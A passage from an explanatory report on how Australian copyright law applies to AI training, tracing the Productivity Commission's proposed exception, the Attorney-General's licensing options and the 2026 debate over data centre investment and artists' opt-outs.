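# Grayndler artists and Australia's proposed AI copyright opt-out

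## How Australian copyright law applies to AI training

In October 2026, artists and people running creative businesses in Grayndler, the Sydney electorate of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, objected to proposals that would let AI companies train models on published Australian works unless the copyright owner opts out. Companies train a model by running it over very large collections of text, images, sound or video and adjusting its internal numbers. The proposals are consultation options, not adopted policy, as EconoTimes noted in *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (2026). Whether they would take anything away from artists depends on the rights artists have under existing law.

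### What copyright gives an author

Section 31 of the *Copyright Act 1968* defines copyright as an exclusive right to do certain acts. For written, dramatic and musical works, the main acts are reproducing the work in a material form, publishing it, performing it in public, communicating it to the public and adapting it. For artistic works, the acts are reproducing, publishing and communicating the work. Sound recordings, films and broadcasts have their own copyright, as the legal service Arts Law explains, so one song on a streaming service can involve separate rights in the tune, the lyrics and the recording, each with a different owner.

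Because the right is exclusive, anyone else who wants to do one of those acts needs permission first, unless an exception applies. The lawyers Chambers, Campbell and Anderson (2025) write in *The copyright dilemma of AI* that anyone who wants copyright material for AI development in Australia must currently get a licence from the owner. Silence counts as refusal, so a novelist who has never heard of AI training is in the same legal position as one who has written to every AI company to say no.

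Copyright protection is automatic, according to the Queensland Law Handbook (2026), once a work is original, exists in material form and has some connection with Australia. Originality requires only that the author used skill and labour and did not copy. Authors do not have to register their work or put a © on it, so Australia has no complete register of works and owners for a developer to consult.

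Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself, so an illustrator owns her drawings but not her style. Morrow (2026), in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay*, argues that AI developers can exploit this gap, because a model can extract the patterns in songs and books without copying them verbatim. Morrow also points out that the law is designed for a single author and a fixed, finished work, so it fits badly with First Nations knowledge, which communities hold collectively and keep changing.

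The Queensland Law Handbook explains that copyright is personal property, which its owner can sell or license. A publisher or record label may therefore hold the legal power to refuse the use of a work for AI training, and the artist may have no say.

### Where training makes copies

The legal risk for developers begins when they copy works to train a model, before it learns the patterns Morrow discusses. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *What AI and copyright means for Australian data centre operators* that ingesting works involves reproducing and adapting them, which can infringe copyright without a licence or an exception. This could apply to a short story copied from its author's website.

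In the collecting stage, a program downloads the page to the developer's server, and that download is a reproduction. The Act does not define "reproduction", but the Queensland Law Handbook gives typing, photocopying and scanning as examples, and *The Law Handbook 2024* treats a file on a hard drive as being in material form. The developer then stores the story in a dataset, usually with backups and duplicates on other machines, and each copy engages the reproduction right again. A developer who puts the dataset online for others may also be communicating the story to the public.

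Software then cleans the text by stripping out menus and advertisements and discarding duplicates, and converts it into tokens, which are numbered fragments of words. These steps typically write new versions of the file, which are further reproductions. The adaptation right probably matters less here than the reference to "adapting" suggests, because the Act largely confines adaptation of text to translations, dramatisations and versions told in pictures, and gives artistic works no adaptation right.

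During training, the computer loads batches of tokens into working memory, the model predicts the next fragment, and the software adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the error. Any copy in memory may last only a fraction of a second, which gives developers a better argument at this stage. *The Law Handbook 2024* cites a ruling that part of a PlayStation game in a console's memory was not in material form, because nobody could reproduce the game from there. But that case arose before amendments that took effect in 2005, which extended "material form" to storage whether or not anyone can reproduce the work from it, so the ruling is weak support today. The *Copyright Act 1968* also has exceptions for temporary copies made in the course of a communication (section 43A) or as part of a technical process of using a work (section 43B). Section 43B does not cover temporary copies made from an infringing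 copy, so it would not apply if the original download was unlawful.

Training produces a file of numbers, and people disagree about whether it contains a copy of the story. Models can sometimes repeat passages from their training data, which suggests that in some sense it does, though no one could open the file and find the story there.

If a user asks an AI service for a story and it returns a substantial part of an author's text, the service has probably reproduced and communicated the work. A new story written in a similar style does not infringe any of the exclusive rights. A developer could still be liable for the copies on its servers, even if neither the finished model nor its output infringes copyright.

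### Fair dealing and fair use

Australia's main defences for unlicensed copying are called "fair dealing". The user must show that the copying was fair and served a purpose listed in the statute. *Federal Gov rules out copyright text and data mining exception for AI*, by Dundas Lawyers, lists the purposes as research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, reporting news, and legal advice.

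Most of these have nothing to do with building a language model. Research or study comes closest, and a developer could say that training is a form of research. The trouble is that commercial developers copy whole works, in bulk, to make a product for sale, and the fairness test for research looks at the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work. There is an unhelpful precedent as well. In 1990 the Federal Court refused the research defence to a press-clipping company that copied newspaper articles for paying clients. Media monitoring companies can now buy a licence that covers both press clippings and webscraping, according to the Copyright Agency (2025), in its *Response to CAIRG Copyright and AI Consultation Paper*. (The Copyright Agency is a collecting society, an organisation that licenses works for many rights holders at once and distributes the fees. Its field is mainly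 text and images.)

Pinsent Masons reports a general view that the fair dealing purposes are too narrow to cover large-scale commercial training, though no judge has tested this view in a case involving an AI company. A university researcher training a small model on a few articles would have a stronger fair dealing case than a company copying millions of books.

In the United States, use for any purpose can qualify as "fair use", and a judge weighs the purpose, the kind of work, the amount taken and the harm to the market. In *Bartz v Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge held that training the AI company's Claude model on books was fair use and called it "quintessentially transformative", as Dundas Lawyers recount. The same judge did not excuse Anthropic for keeping pirated books in a permanent library. In an October 2026 letter to Albanese, News Media Alliance (2026) and other rights holders'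 groups maintained that the US does not allow unfettered use of copyright works for training without negotiation. The word "unfettered" matters because American law has allowed some training without permission, and judges are settling the limits case by case.

An Australian judge could not follow the *Bartz* reasoning directly, because the list of purposes does not include transformative use. The Australian Law Reform Commission recommended a fair use exception in 2013 and the Productivity Commission returned to the idea in 2016, according to Milicevic and Giles's *Copyright and AI* (2025), but Australia still has no such exception. The latest reform is narrower and lets universities and cultural institutions use works whose owners they cannot find after a reasonably diligent search, according to ANU Library's *Copyright Amendment Act 2026* (2026). The government left AI to a continuing consultation,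 LexBlog reported.

### Training abroad

Copyright is territorial. Under section 36 of the Copyright Act 1968, a person infringes by doing one of the owner's exclusive acts in Australia, or by authorising someone else to do it there. Australian law therefore applies if a company downloads a short story to a server in Melbourne, but if the server is in Virginia, American law applies to that copy, and the author may have to sue in the United States and face a fair use defence.

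An author has a harder case against a company that trained its model overseas and then offers it to Australians than against one that trained its model in Australia, because she has to show that something unlawful happened in Australia. She could rely on output that repeats her text, if she can get the model to produce it. She might also argue that the model itself is an infringing article that the company has imported. Getty Images made a similar argument in London against the AI company Stability AI, after dropping its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court there held that the model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty's pictures. An Australian court need not follow that decision, but the case shows how much a copyright claim can depend on where the model was trained.

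Strict Australian copyright law most affects companies that train their models in Australia, and a company can avoid much of it by training elsewhere. Pinsent Masons note that the place of training affects which copyright regime applies, and so affects demand for Australian data centres. The government wants to "unlock AI training in Australia", as quoted in Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*. In July 2026, Anthropic linked an investment of $21.6 billion to copyright certainty, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026). A firm rule protects artists' works from copying in Australia but gives them little control over copying abroad, which the Copyright Agency is treating as a separate question of compensation.

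No Australian court has yet decided whether training an AI model infringes copyright. That leaves open whether the research or study exception could cover commercial training, whether brief copies in memory count, whether a trained model contains a copy of the works it was trained on, and whether offering a foreign-trained model in Australia infringes copyright. A ruling may eventually come from a class action that lawyers began investigating in November 2026, reportedly the country's first on AI copyright. The Queenslander's *Artists eye class action over AI copyright ‘theft’* (2026) described it as only a potential case.

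Proving that a developer used a work may be as big an obstacle for creators as the law itself. Developers often do not disclose what they trained on, and the Copyright Agency says that a developer who sees little risk in training without a licence has little incentive to buy one. The agency mentions a French proposal to presume that an AI provider used a work, so that creators would no longer have to prove it.

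### Ways of permitting use

A government that wants more AI training to happen lawfully has several options, which differ mostly in who can refuse to let a work be used. The table lists the usual ones.

| Arrangement | Who may refuse | Who sets the price | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licence | Either side | The two parties | The rights holder who agreed |
| Collecting society licence | Rights holders, by not joining or by withdrawing works | The society and the user, with recourse to the Copyright Tribunal | Members, through the society |
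| Statutory licence | No rights holder | The parties, or the Tribunal if they disagree | Rights holders, usually through a society |
| Extended collective licence | Members and non-members, by excluding their works | Usually the society and the user | Members and non-members whose works the licence covers |
| Exception without an opt-out | No rights holder | Nobody, since use is free | Nobody |
| Opt-out model | Rights holders, if they take the recognised step | Depends on the scheme | Depends on the scheme, and possibly nobody |

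A statutory licence is a permission that Parliament grants in return for payment. Schools already rely on one, and the Copyright Agency says that under it, teachers don't need to find owners or even check whether a source is pirated. The agency also says the licence costs less to administer than a voluntary scheme, which can become unviable if there are too many withdrawals. Statutory licences already cover some AI use. The government licence can cover any AI activity for government purposes, and the education licence lets a teacher put someone else's material into a chatbot prompt if the use is solely educational.

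The price is the weak point of a statutory licence. Either side can ask the Copyright Tribunal, a specialist body, to set the fee, and even parties who negotiate privately do so knowing they have that option. But Parliament can limit the fees the Tribunal sets. For example, old caps still restrict what radio stations pay to broadcast sound recordings, regardless of what the recordings are now worth.

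Extended collective licensing applies a collecting society's licence to copyright owners who never joined the society, unless they exclude their works. Collecting societies disagree about it. Screenrights (2025), which made $43.5 million available to its film and television members in 2024/25, supports the idea, citing a survey of its members and the need to improve smaller copyright holders' access to licensing. The Copyright Agency expects limited benefits for text and images, where it already has voluntary licences, and thinks the administrative costs would outweigh the value of the extra works. Chambers and colleagues note that the licence is worth less to developers if many owners exclude their works.

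An exception to copyright removes the need for permission. The best-known proposal is a text and data mining exception, which would allow copying for computer analysis. Some technology companies wanted a broad version, which Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled out. It would have let developers use Australian works "for free and without permission", as she put it in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*.

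"Opt-out" causes the most confusion because it describes a default without specifying whether rights holders are paid. An extended collective licence is an opt-out model that includes payment. An exception with an opt-out, which Morrow lists among the options Britain considered, need not include payment. Lawyers also say that a member can "opt out" of an ordinary collecting society licence, but that member chose to join. The two models that surfaced in September 2026 instead allow use until the rights holder blocks it.

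A promise of payment does not settle the question of permission. Bansal (2026) explains in *AI is learning from creators' work* that a payment scheme assumes training can go ahead once someone pays, whereas plaintiffs in a class action argue that it should not have happened without consent. A statutory licence, even a generous one, would not help a composer who wants to keep her music out of AI, though it might help one who would gladly take the money but cannot get an AI company to answer his emails.

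## August to December 2025: an exception is proposed and ruled out

The political dispute over AI training grew out of an inquiry into productivity. In December 2024 Treasurer Jim Chalmers asked the Productivity Commission, the government's independent advisory body on economic and social policy, how Australia could speed up its slow productivity growth. Data and digital technology was one of the five topics he set. The Commission published its interim report on that topic, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), on 5 August 2025. The report's headline estimate was that AI as a whole would probably add more than $116 billion to economic activity over a decade. The Commission did not estimate the effect of changing copyright law.

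### The interim report

Copyright took up about five pages, as a case study of a law that AI might have made outdated. The commission listed three options. The government could leave the law unchanged, and copyright owners would keep enforcing their rights through the courts. It could make licensing easier, for example through collecting societies. Or it could add text and data mining to the list of fair dealing purposes, which would let developers copy works without permission or payment as long as the use was fair.

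The commission considered a new fair dealing exception because the government had already shown little interest in American-style fair use. Its case for an exception came from the Australian Law Reform Commission, which argued in 2013 that data mining is a "non-expressive" use. On this view, a computer that searches a million novels for patterns is not reading them as novels, and copyright was never meant to protect the information in them. But the argument predates models that can write novels, and it hardly covers models whose output competes with the works they learned from.

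The commission claimed only modest benefits for an exception. Australians could already use large AI models that companies had trained overseas, partly on unlicensed works, and an exception was unlikely to change that. It was also unclear whether an exception would bring the training of large models to Australia. The commission thought it might help research institutions and medical technology firms build smaller, specialised models. It also said an exception would not be a "blank cheque", because the fairness test would protect owners' commercial interests. But an owner would probably have to discover a use and then go to court to challenge it as unfair, which would be hard for an individual artist such as a poet.

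### The Senate hearing

On 30 September 2025 the commission appeared before a Senate inquiry into national cultural policy. Its representatives admitted that they had not consulted major creative organisations, including those that collect royalties, according to Startup Daily's *AI is ‘taking money away’ from content creators, Senate committee told* (2025). They had consulted Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. They also admitted that they had not modelled how an exception would affect the creative economy. Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young and Liberal senator Sarah Henderson, who rarely agree, both accused the commission of "waving the white flag" on protecting artists, according to Brennan's *'It doesn't understand what a lounge room in Shepperton smells like'* (2025).

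The complaint about consultation was fair, but the commission had not ignored artists entirely. Its interim report cites written responses from the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, the recording industry, the Copyright Agency and the arts funding body Creative Australia, so the commission knew that they objected to unlicensed training. But it seems not to have met them to discuss an exception before suggesting one.

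The commission could defend its lack of modelling by saying that an interim report is the stage for seeking evidence, and it had asked the public about costs and risks. That did not satisfy the Australian Writers' Guild, which questioned in *Australian writers blast Productivity Commission’s lack of modelling in AI Report* whether the commission was fit to publish recommendations that could dismantle copyright protections.

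The commission replied that it had not recommended copyright exemptions for AI (Sinha, 2025, *August report didn't recommend AI copyright exemptions, Australian economic adviser says*). Commissioner Stephen King said copyright was a case study, chosen to show why the government should check existing laws for gaps (Milicevic and Giles). He also said the commission had received more than 400 submissions on copyright since August and had been consulting widely.

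King was right that none of the draft recommendations mentioned copyright, but artists had good reason to treat the exception as an active proposal. Three of the four sets of questions the commission asked the public about copyright were about the exception, including how Parliament should write it into the Act. The commission's chair, Danielle Wood, had also suggested publicly that changing copyright law could help local AI companies compete.

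The musicians who gave evidence wanted developers to buy licences. APRA AMCOS chief executive Dean Ormston said technology companies that refused to use existing licensing were the real barrier to AI innovation, according to The Music's *APRA AMCOS On Tech Companies & AI*. The rapper Adam Briggs was worried about First Nations protocols on who may tell a story and when. Arts Law's *Artists’ rights are compromised in the productivity commission’s data and digital technology* makes a related complaint that the commission had not considered the likely effect of an exception on First Nations artists.

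Holly Rankin, who performs as Jack River, also criticised opt-out systems, although the interim report had not proposed one for Australia. She told the committee that such systems pit "single Australians" against "global, billion-dollar companies", and that some companies had ignored copyright owners' requests.

### What Rowland ruled out

On 26 October 2025, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland appeared to settle the matter when she announced that the government was consulting on possible updates to copyright law and that "this will not include a Text and Data Mining Exception". The next day, in *Questions without notice* (Rowland 2025), she told Parliament that "we have ruled out a text and data mining exception".

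None of those sentences contains the word "broad". Rowland used it once in the release, to describe the "broad Text and Data Mining Exception" that some in the technology sector had asked for. Others soon applied it to the decision itself. Mallesons, the law firm that published *Creators first?* (2025), wrote on 30 October that the government had ruled out a broad exception. On the same day Templeman (2025), the government's Special Envoy for the Arts, described the decision as a refusal to allow "broad-scale mining" of creative content. Templeman had asked Rowland the question in Parliament three days earlier.

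Rowland ruled out "a" text and data mining exception, without qualification, and her department later described the decision in the same way. Her words do not support the reading that the government excluded only broad exceptions, which would leave it free to introduce a narrow one, perhaps for non-commercial research, or one that let owners opt out.

Still, Rowland did not promise that every artist would be asked before their work was used, though many may have heard her announcement that way. She objected that the technology sector's proposal would let developers use works "for free and without permission". That objection does not cover a scheme that charged developers or let owners refuse, even if developers no longer had to ask first. The same release also raised the possibility of a new paid licensing framework, one version of which would take away an owner's right to refuse. Rowland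 spoke of "ensuring creators are compensated", and two of the four supporters she quoted in Parliament said that people should be paid for their work.

Her assurance that there were "no plans to weaken copyright protections" also described the government's present intention. The announcement changed no law, and the same government or a later one could change the policy.

### Options A, B and C

Rowland handed the licensing question to the Copyright and AI Reference Group, which her predecessor set up in December 2023 to consult creators, technology companies and others. The Attorney-General's Department's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG)* lists OpenAI, Google, Meta, News Corp Australia, the Australian Society of Authors, the national science agency CSIRO, and libraries and universities among the participants. After the group met on 28 October 2025, the department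 sent participants a consultation paper, with responses due by 11 December.

Option A was to keep voluntary licensing. The department wrote that one advantage was that Australia would avoid changing a complex law on the basis of "possibly inaccurate expectations" about a fast-moving technology, as quoted in *The copyright dilemma of AI*. The drawbacks were cost and delay. Developers might also be unable to find the owners of some works, such as a story posted online under a screen name.

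Option B was a new statutory licence, with one fee for a whole category of material. A developer could start copying before the fee was settled if it promised in writing to pay. Copyright owners would lose the power to refuse. Some developers also disliked the idea, because their overseas competitors might get the same material for nothing.

Option C was extended collective licensing. The department recognised that the licence might not be worth running if the owners of the most useful material excluded their works. It was also unclear what would happen if someone opted out while a model was being trained, and some owners might resent having to act to keep their works out. The department noted that critics of copyright exceptions overseas had likewise complained that opt-outs put the burden on owners instead of on the people who want to use their work. The government's consultation paper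 included that objection almost a year before the opt-out proposals of September 2026 became known.

The paper also dealt with enforcement. Rowland had proposed a small claims forum for lower-value copyright cases, which her department had explored in a 2022 review. An illustrator with a few thousand dollars at stake might sue only if a cheaper forum were available. But the department's description links the forum to infringement in AI outputs. That suggests the illustrator could use it if a chatbot produced a copy of her drawing, but perhaps not if a company had copied the drawing to train the chatbot.

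### Who wanted what

The responses did not divide neatly between artists and technology companies. Screenrights, the film and television collecting society, wanted Option C. The Copyright Agency and the main technology industry body to make a submission were both content with Option A.

Screenrights' *Submission responding to the Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025) draws partly on a survey of its members. Of those who responded, 64.2% were willing to license their work to AI developers or not opposed to it. Within that group, 82.3% said they could not arrange a licence themselves or were unsure whether they could. About half of all respondents were therefore open to licensing but not confident that they could arrange it themselves. Because members chose whether to answer a survey about AI licensing, the results are only a rough guide to the membership's views and a poor guide to those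 of artists in general.

Screenrights argued that voluntary licensing fails small owners because negotiating a licence can cost more than the licence would earn. The problem is worse in film, where several people may own rights in one production. A voluntary collective licence needs every owner's consent, so it can stall when some do not reply, even if nobody objects.

It opposed a statutory licence because 35.8% of respondents would not license their work to AI developers at all, some for moral or cultural reasons. It argued that Parliament should override an owner's refusal only for a clear public purpose, such as education, and that commercial AI development does not qualify.

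Suppose an AI company wanted to train on thousands of Australian documentaries. Under the scheme Screenrights described, the collecting society would first seek consent from a substantial share of its members who own such films. It would then apply for authorisation, probably from the competition regulator, and advertise the licence so that members and non-members could withdraw their films. It would negotiate a price and conditions with the company only after these steps, and would have to treat members and non-members equally. The company could not copy anything under the licence until the two sides had agreed on terms.

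That last condition explains how Screenrights could support a licence with an opt-out and, in the same submission, condemn opt-outs from AI scraping as "totally ineffective". Under its scheme, a collecting society bargains for film-makers who do nothing and can turn an AI company down, whereas under a scraping opt-out the company can use their work for free. The distinction is real, though Screenrights had an interest in the outcome because it would be an obvious candidate to run the new licence.

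The Copyright Agency saw no need for new legislation. In its *Response to CAIRG Copyright and AI Consultation Paper*, it wrote that it knew of no unmet demand for licences to text and images, and that it had itself asked AI developers what they needed. It preferred that the government require legally sourced content in the AI products it buys and the AI projects it funds. Screenrights endorsed both ideas. The two societies probably disagreed about Option C because the agency already had voluntary licences covering many writers and publishers, while Screenrights had found such licences very hard to arrange for film.

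The technology industry body, the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), pointed in its *Submission on the Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025) to OpenAI's agreements with News Corp and the *Financial Times*, and Amazon's with the *New York Times*, as proof that voluntary licensing works. It thought that a government scheme would stop a young market from developing, that both sides would lobby over rates instead of making deals, and that smaller companies could not afford long tribunal disputes. These are reasonable objections to a statutory licence. The association went too far in claiming that Option C would also force owners to license regardless of their wishes, because owners could exclude their works. Its examples also came from some of the world's largest publishers, so they do not do much to answer Screenrights' point about small owners.

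The AIIA also praised tools that let a website tell AI crawlers to stay away. The Business Council of Australia, which represents the country's largest employers, went further in its *Submission to Attorney-General’s Department’s consultation on copyright and AI*. It called voluntary licensing the "backbone" of the system, but it also asked for legal certainty for developers to train on "lawfully accessed materials" and for further consultation on opt-outs. Those requests are hard to reconcile with voluntary licensing, under which an owner's silence already counts as refusal and there is no need to opt out. Supporters of "voluntary licensing" therefore had rather different ideas about what should happen to a work when its owner says nothing.

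### The commission's final report

The final version of the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* is dated 10 December 2025, a day before responses on the three options were due. By then the commission had held a roundtable on copyright and read hundreds of submissions about the exception. It concluded that changing the law would be premature, and that the government should watch developments for three years and then consider an independent review if the problems remained.

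The commission accepted much of what the creative industries had said about licensing. Books, music, films and journalism have owners whom a developer can find and negotiate with, and deals were emerging, so the commission thought the government should leave that market alone. It was less hopeful about licensing the rest of the web. There are some 200 million active websites, many with no named owner, and each is worth almost nothing to an AI company. Yet developers rely on them heavily. Common Crawl, which runs a free archive of web pages, estimates that the archive supplies 70–90% of the training data for many language models. The commission could therefore be right that a developer could not lawfully build a general chatbot in Australia from the work of professional writers and publishers alone, even if the Copyright Agency was right that they were ready to license it.

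Even so, the Productivity Commission thought an exception could do damage that would be hard to undo. Developers might stop negotiating licences. If the exception hurt artists, Parliament could repeal it, but repeal would not undo the training already done under it. Limiting the exception to the open web would not solve this, because many newspapers and magazines publish the same work online and in print.

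The commission had doubts about Option C as well. A collecting society might have to keep records on hundreds of millions of websites and divide the money among millions of owners, and developers might still prefer to train in a country where they could use the material for free. The commission was also sceptical of opt-outs. Only the European Union had attached one to a text and data mining exception, and the commission judged that the EU's opt-out had not worked so far.

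The evidence on economic benefits was still thin. The commission found no modelling of how a change in copyright law would affect investment in AI training in Australia. The closest was a British estimate that a commercial exception would raise investment in text and data mining by £0.8–1.8 billion, an amount the commission called "very modest" for an economy of that size. Electricity prices and the supply of skilled workers also affect where companies train their models. Creative industry bodies had commissioned forecasts of artists' losses, but these were highly uncertain too.

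Rowland had ruled out an exception, but the commission wanted to postpone the decision until about the end of 2028. It thought an exception might become appropriate if creators' incomes kept growing and the limits on AI training became clearer. If incomes fell significantly, it thought the government might consider a compensated scheme.

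## January to August 2026: data centre investment and the promise of artists' control

The Productivity Commission had advised waiting three years, but some AI companies were already choosing where to build outside the United States. Anthropic told officials that Australia was high on its list of places for data centres, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's brief *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, at a summit in India on 18 February 2026. Officials hoped to learn about Anthropic's concerns with Australian copyright and to ask about alternatives "outside the Copyright Act", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Bilateral* (2026).

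### Labor divides

On 23 March Charlton said publicly that copyright law was "not working" in the AI age. He suggested that the government might change it, both to attract investment and to help rights holders pursue technology companies for infringement. Three days later, The Age's *Labor Split Over Renewed Push for AI* (2026) cited an unnamed senior government source who described two camps. Charlton, Industry Minister Tim Ayres and Assistant Treasurer Daniel Mulino wanted the investment, while Rowland, Arts Minister Tony Burke and Communications Minister Anika Wells were reassuring artists and the media. The source was hardly neutral, accusing the first group of doing "the bidding for big tech". However, Guardian Australia's *AI companies want to water down Australia’s copyright laws* put four of the same ministers on the same sides in July.

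Ed Husic, whom Ayres had replaced as industry minister, said on the record that the companies "should pay up, pure and simple". Charlton then told Sky News that copyright holders should get compensation. That left open whether they could refuse. Rowland told an industry event at Parliament House that she was "extremely proud" of having ruled out an exception, according to ARIA's *Australia's creative and media sectors unite at Parliament House* (2026). (ARIA represents the recording industry.)

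In April Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the government, mainly on AI safety, research, skills and energy. In a brief for Chalmers before his own meeting with Amodei, Treasury (2026) advised him to encourage the company to keep negotiating licences with large rights holders. Officials also disputed Anthropic's claim that American law was settled in its favour, pointing to 81 AI copyright cases under way in the United States.

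### The reported offer

In late June a whistleblower contacted the office of David Pocock, an independent senator for the Australian Capital Territory. According to Guardian Australia, the whistleblower said industry wanted a copyright carve-out and was offering at least $50 billion in data centre investment, plus contributions to a fund for creatives worth $350 million a year. Pocock told the Senate that Cabinet was considering "the ultimate dirty deal".

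The reports agree that the idea came from industry. MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *On our terms* describes an industry proposal presented to Cabinet, and the *Australian Financial Review* reported that Anthropic was pushing for such a deal. But nobody has published the proposal, and it is not established that Anthropic wrote it. Australasian Lawyer reported that Treasury's March brief indicated Anthropic wanted clarity about its obligations but had not asked for an outright exemption. Anthropic may have asked for more by June, or the offer may have come from several companies. Anthropic's own planned investment of about $21.6 billion was less than half of the $50 billion.

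*AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) relays the *Financial Review*'s description of the fund, which companies would have paid into every year on a "subscription-type" model. Some accounts, such as the newsletter writer Graham Lovelace's, give the $350 million figure without saying how often companies would pay it, so it looks like a single payment. The $50 billion was a total with no published timetable. That figure was imprecise, since Pocock also spoke in the Senate of "a couple of hundred billion dollars in datacentres".

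The government called Pocock's claims inaccurate and repeated that it had no plans to weaken copyright, but the reported denial did not specify what he had got wrong. Ministers could have received a pitch from industry without intending to accept it, so the tip and the denial might both be mostly true. Anonymous sources in government and industry told Guardian Australia that such a deal was unlikely, though the same report said AI companies had told the government that copyright was a "main barrier" to training models in Australia. Anthropic declined to comment on the negotiations.

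### What the fund would pay

No published account said which creators would qualify for the fund, so any figure per person is rough. ARIA's *Open letter* counts more than 95,700 creative businesses in Australia. Dividing $350 million equally among them would give each about $3,660 a year, but a "business" may be one freelance photographer or a publisher with a large staff. According to the letter, the sector employs hundreds of thousands of people. If 200,000 people shared the money equally, each would get $1,750 a year, and if 500,000 did, each would get $700.

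A real fund would probably not pay everyone the same. If it paid according to sales or airplay, most of the money would go to people who already earn the most, while a flat payment would give a hobbyist as much as a novelist whose books a company had copied in full.

For comparison, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay US$1.5 billion to settle the American authors' case over pirated books, a one-off payment of roughly US$3,000 (about $4,300) a book. In music, APRA AMCOS estimated that creators in Australia and New Zealand could lose more than $500 million over four years, or about $125 million a year, without a mandatory licensing framework, according to The Daily Aus' *Who's winning the AI copyright fight*. The fund was larger, but it would also have had to cover writers, film-makers, journalists and visual artists.

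Josephine Johnston, who runs the Copyright Agency, objected to the fund regardless of its size, saying it would put creators' rights "at the whim of future governments' priorities and the tech sector largesse".

### The case for changing the law

*Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia*, published on 22 June 2026, made the fullest public case for legal certainty. The chief executive of Good Ancestors, a policy charity, wrote it for The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website.

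The case begins with legal risk. A company that moved a dataset from Virginia to Sydney for training would make new copies there, which would be subject to Australian law. Australia also protects foreign works under international treaties, so the company would need permission from foreign authors as well as Australian ones. The article argues that even if the company signed every licence on offer, it could still face lawsuits from owners it could not identify or reach, whom Anthropic calls the "long tail". A model trained only on works that were easy to license would not be competitive with the best models.

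Spending billions on a data centre before a court had ruled on whether its planned use was legal would be risky. A company that lost in court might owe damages, and the judge might also order it to stop the work it had built the centre to do. This is why Treasury wrote in its brief, quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Mulling AI Investment, Anthropic Lobbied Australia on Copyright Law*, that Anthropic would describe its investment as "contingent on clarity of copyright settings".

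This problem mostly concerns data centres that train AI models. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. It needs enormous power in one place, but that place can be far from the model's users. Running a finished model, called inference, means answering millions of separate requests, and customers often want that done nearby or within their own country. The same building can sometimes do both. But an inference centre carries much less copyright risk because it needs only the finished model, not the training dataset with its copied books and songs.

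The Strategist article compares training to a fuel refinery and inference to a petrol station. It argues that a country hosting the refinery has more bargaining power and a better chance of keeping access to the most capable models if governments start restricting them. The analogy slightly overstates the leverage that comes from hosting training. A refinery has to keep running to supply petrol, but a company can copy a finished model to another country in hours, and would own it wherever it was trained. Australia would get real leverage only by attaching conditions to the investment.

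Another argument for a deal is that artists have little control over copying abroad. If the companies go to Canada or Japan, artists may get neither payment nor a say, and the government will have lost its chance to bargain for them. This is probably the best argument because it does not depend on optimistic forecasts of economic growth.

Good Ancestors proposed its own scheme, in which companies would buy a permit to train AI in Australia and get legal certainty and help connecting to the power grid in return. Australian rights holders could opt out. The permit fee would go into general government revenue, and a separate public fund would pay creators, much as the government already compensates authors whose books are in public libraries. Companies would still have to respect paywalls, so publishers could still sell access to their work.

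The article calls this "the opposite" of a text and data mining exception, because companies would pay and accept conditions. A songwriter who had not opted out might see little difference, since a company could copy her song without asking in either case. Limiting the opt-out to Australians could also conflict with the copyright treaties, which generally require a country to give foreign authors the same rights as its own.

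Some supporters of investment wanted a licensing system instead. Mallesons' *Australia's next AI bottleneck* (2026) called for a workable framework for using copyright material "on a fair basis – and fast". According to an article attached to Treasury's brief, the global technology industry was privately warning of an investment window that could close within 18 months. The industry had an interest in saying so, but the warning may also have been true, given how quickly companies were committing money to data centres elsewhere.

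### Whether the investment depends on copyright

The data centre industry's lobby gave a different account of what companies need. In July the *Financial Review* reported that Anthropic was looking for at least 1.4 gigawatts of Australian capacity and hoped to be using 1 gigawatt by the end of 2027 (*Anthropic plans to buy 1.4-GW Australian data centre capacity, AFR reports*, 2026). That is almost as much as the whole existing Australian industry. Belinda Dennett, who heads Data Centres Australia, told Capital Brief that energy supply, grid connections and planning approvals would decide whether an investment of that size went ahead, and did not mention copyright (*'Turning point'*). Her members would profit from building the data centres whatever Anthropic did in them, but they also know what has delayed earlier projects.

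The government's briefs partly support her view. Officials wrote that cheap renewable energy drew Anthropic to Australia, and Treasury listed slow environmental and planning approvals among the barriers AI companies complained about.

Other companies had announced large investments under the existing law. In June 2025 Amazon said it would spend $20 billion on Australian data centres by 2029. In December, about six weeks after Rowland ruled out an exception, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the data centre operator NextDC for a planned $7 billion campus in Sydney. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had already played down fears that strict copyright law would deter investment, according to Capital Brief's *Government backs creatives over AI with copyright law reform*. Anthropic itself opened a Sydney office and said it was exploring extra capacity through local partners. Australian businesses and agencies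 wanted that capacity partly to keep their data in the country.

These examples are good evidence that companies will build data centres in Australia without a change in copyright law, but much weaker evidence about whether they will train models there. Neither Amazon nor OpenAI had committed to training its leading models in Australia, and the capacity Anthropic was exploring through partners was mainly for customers using existing models. So a minister who heard that copyright was blocking "data centres" should have asked what the companies planned to use them for. The companies' legal worry about large-scale training is believable, and Pinsent Masons treat copyright as an important factor for operators alongside energy, land and network connections. Nobody has shown how much of the reported $50 billion was for training, or how much would have gone elsewhere if the law had stayed the same.

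The creative industries' simpler reply was that a company worried about being sued could buy a licence. In *Adjournment debate on AI and the future of the arts*, the independent MP Sophie Scamps said that the Copyright Act already provided "a clear and workable framework". The framework is clear and workable for a record label's catalogue, but it does not help much with an anonymous web page.

### Is voluntary licensing working?

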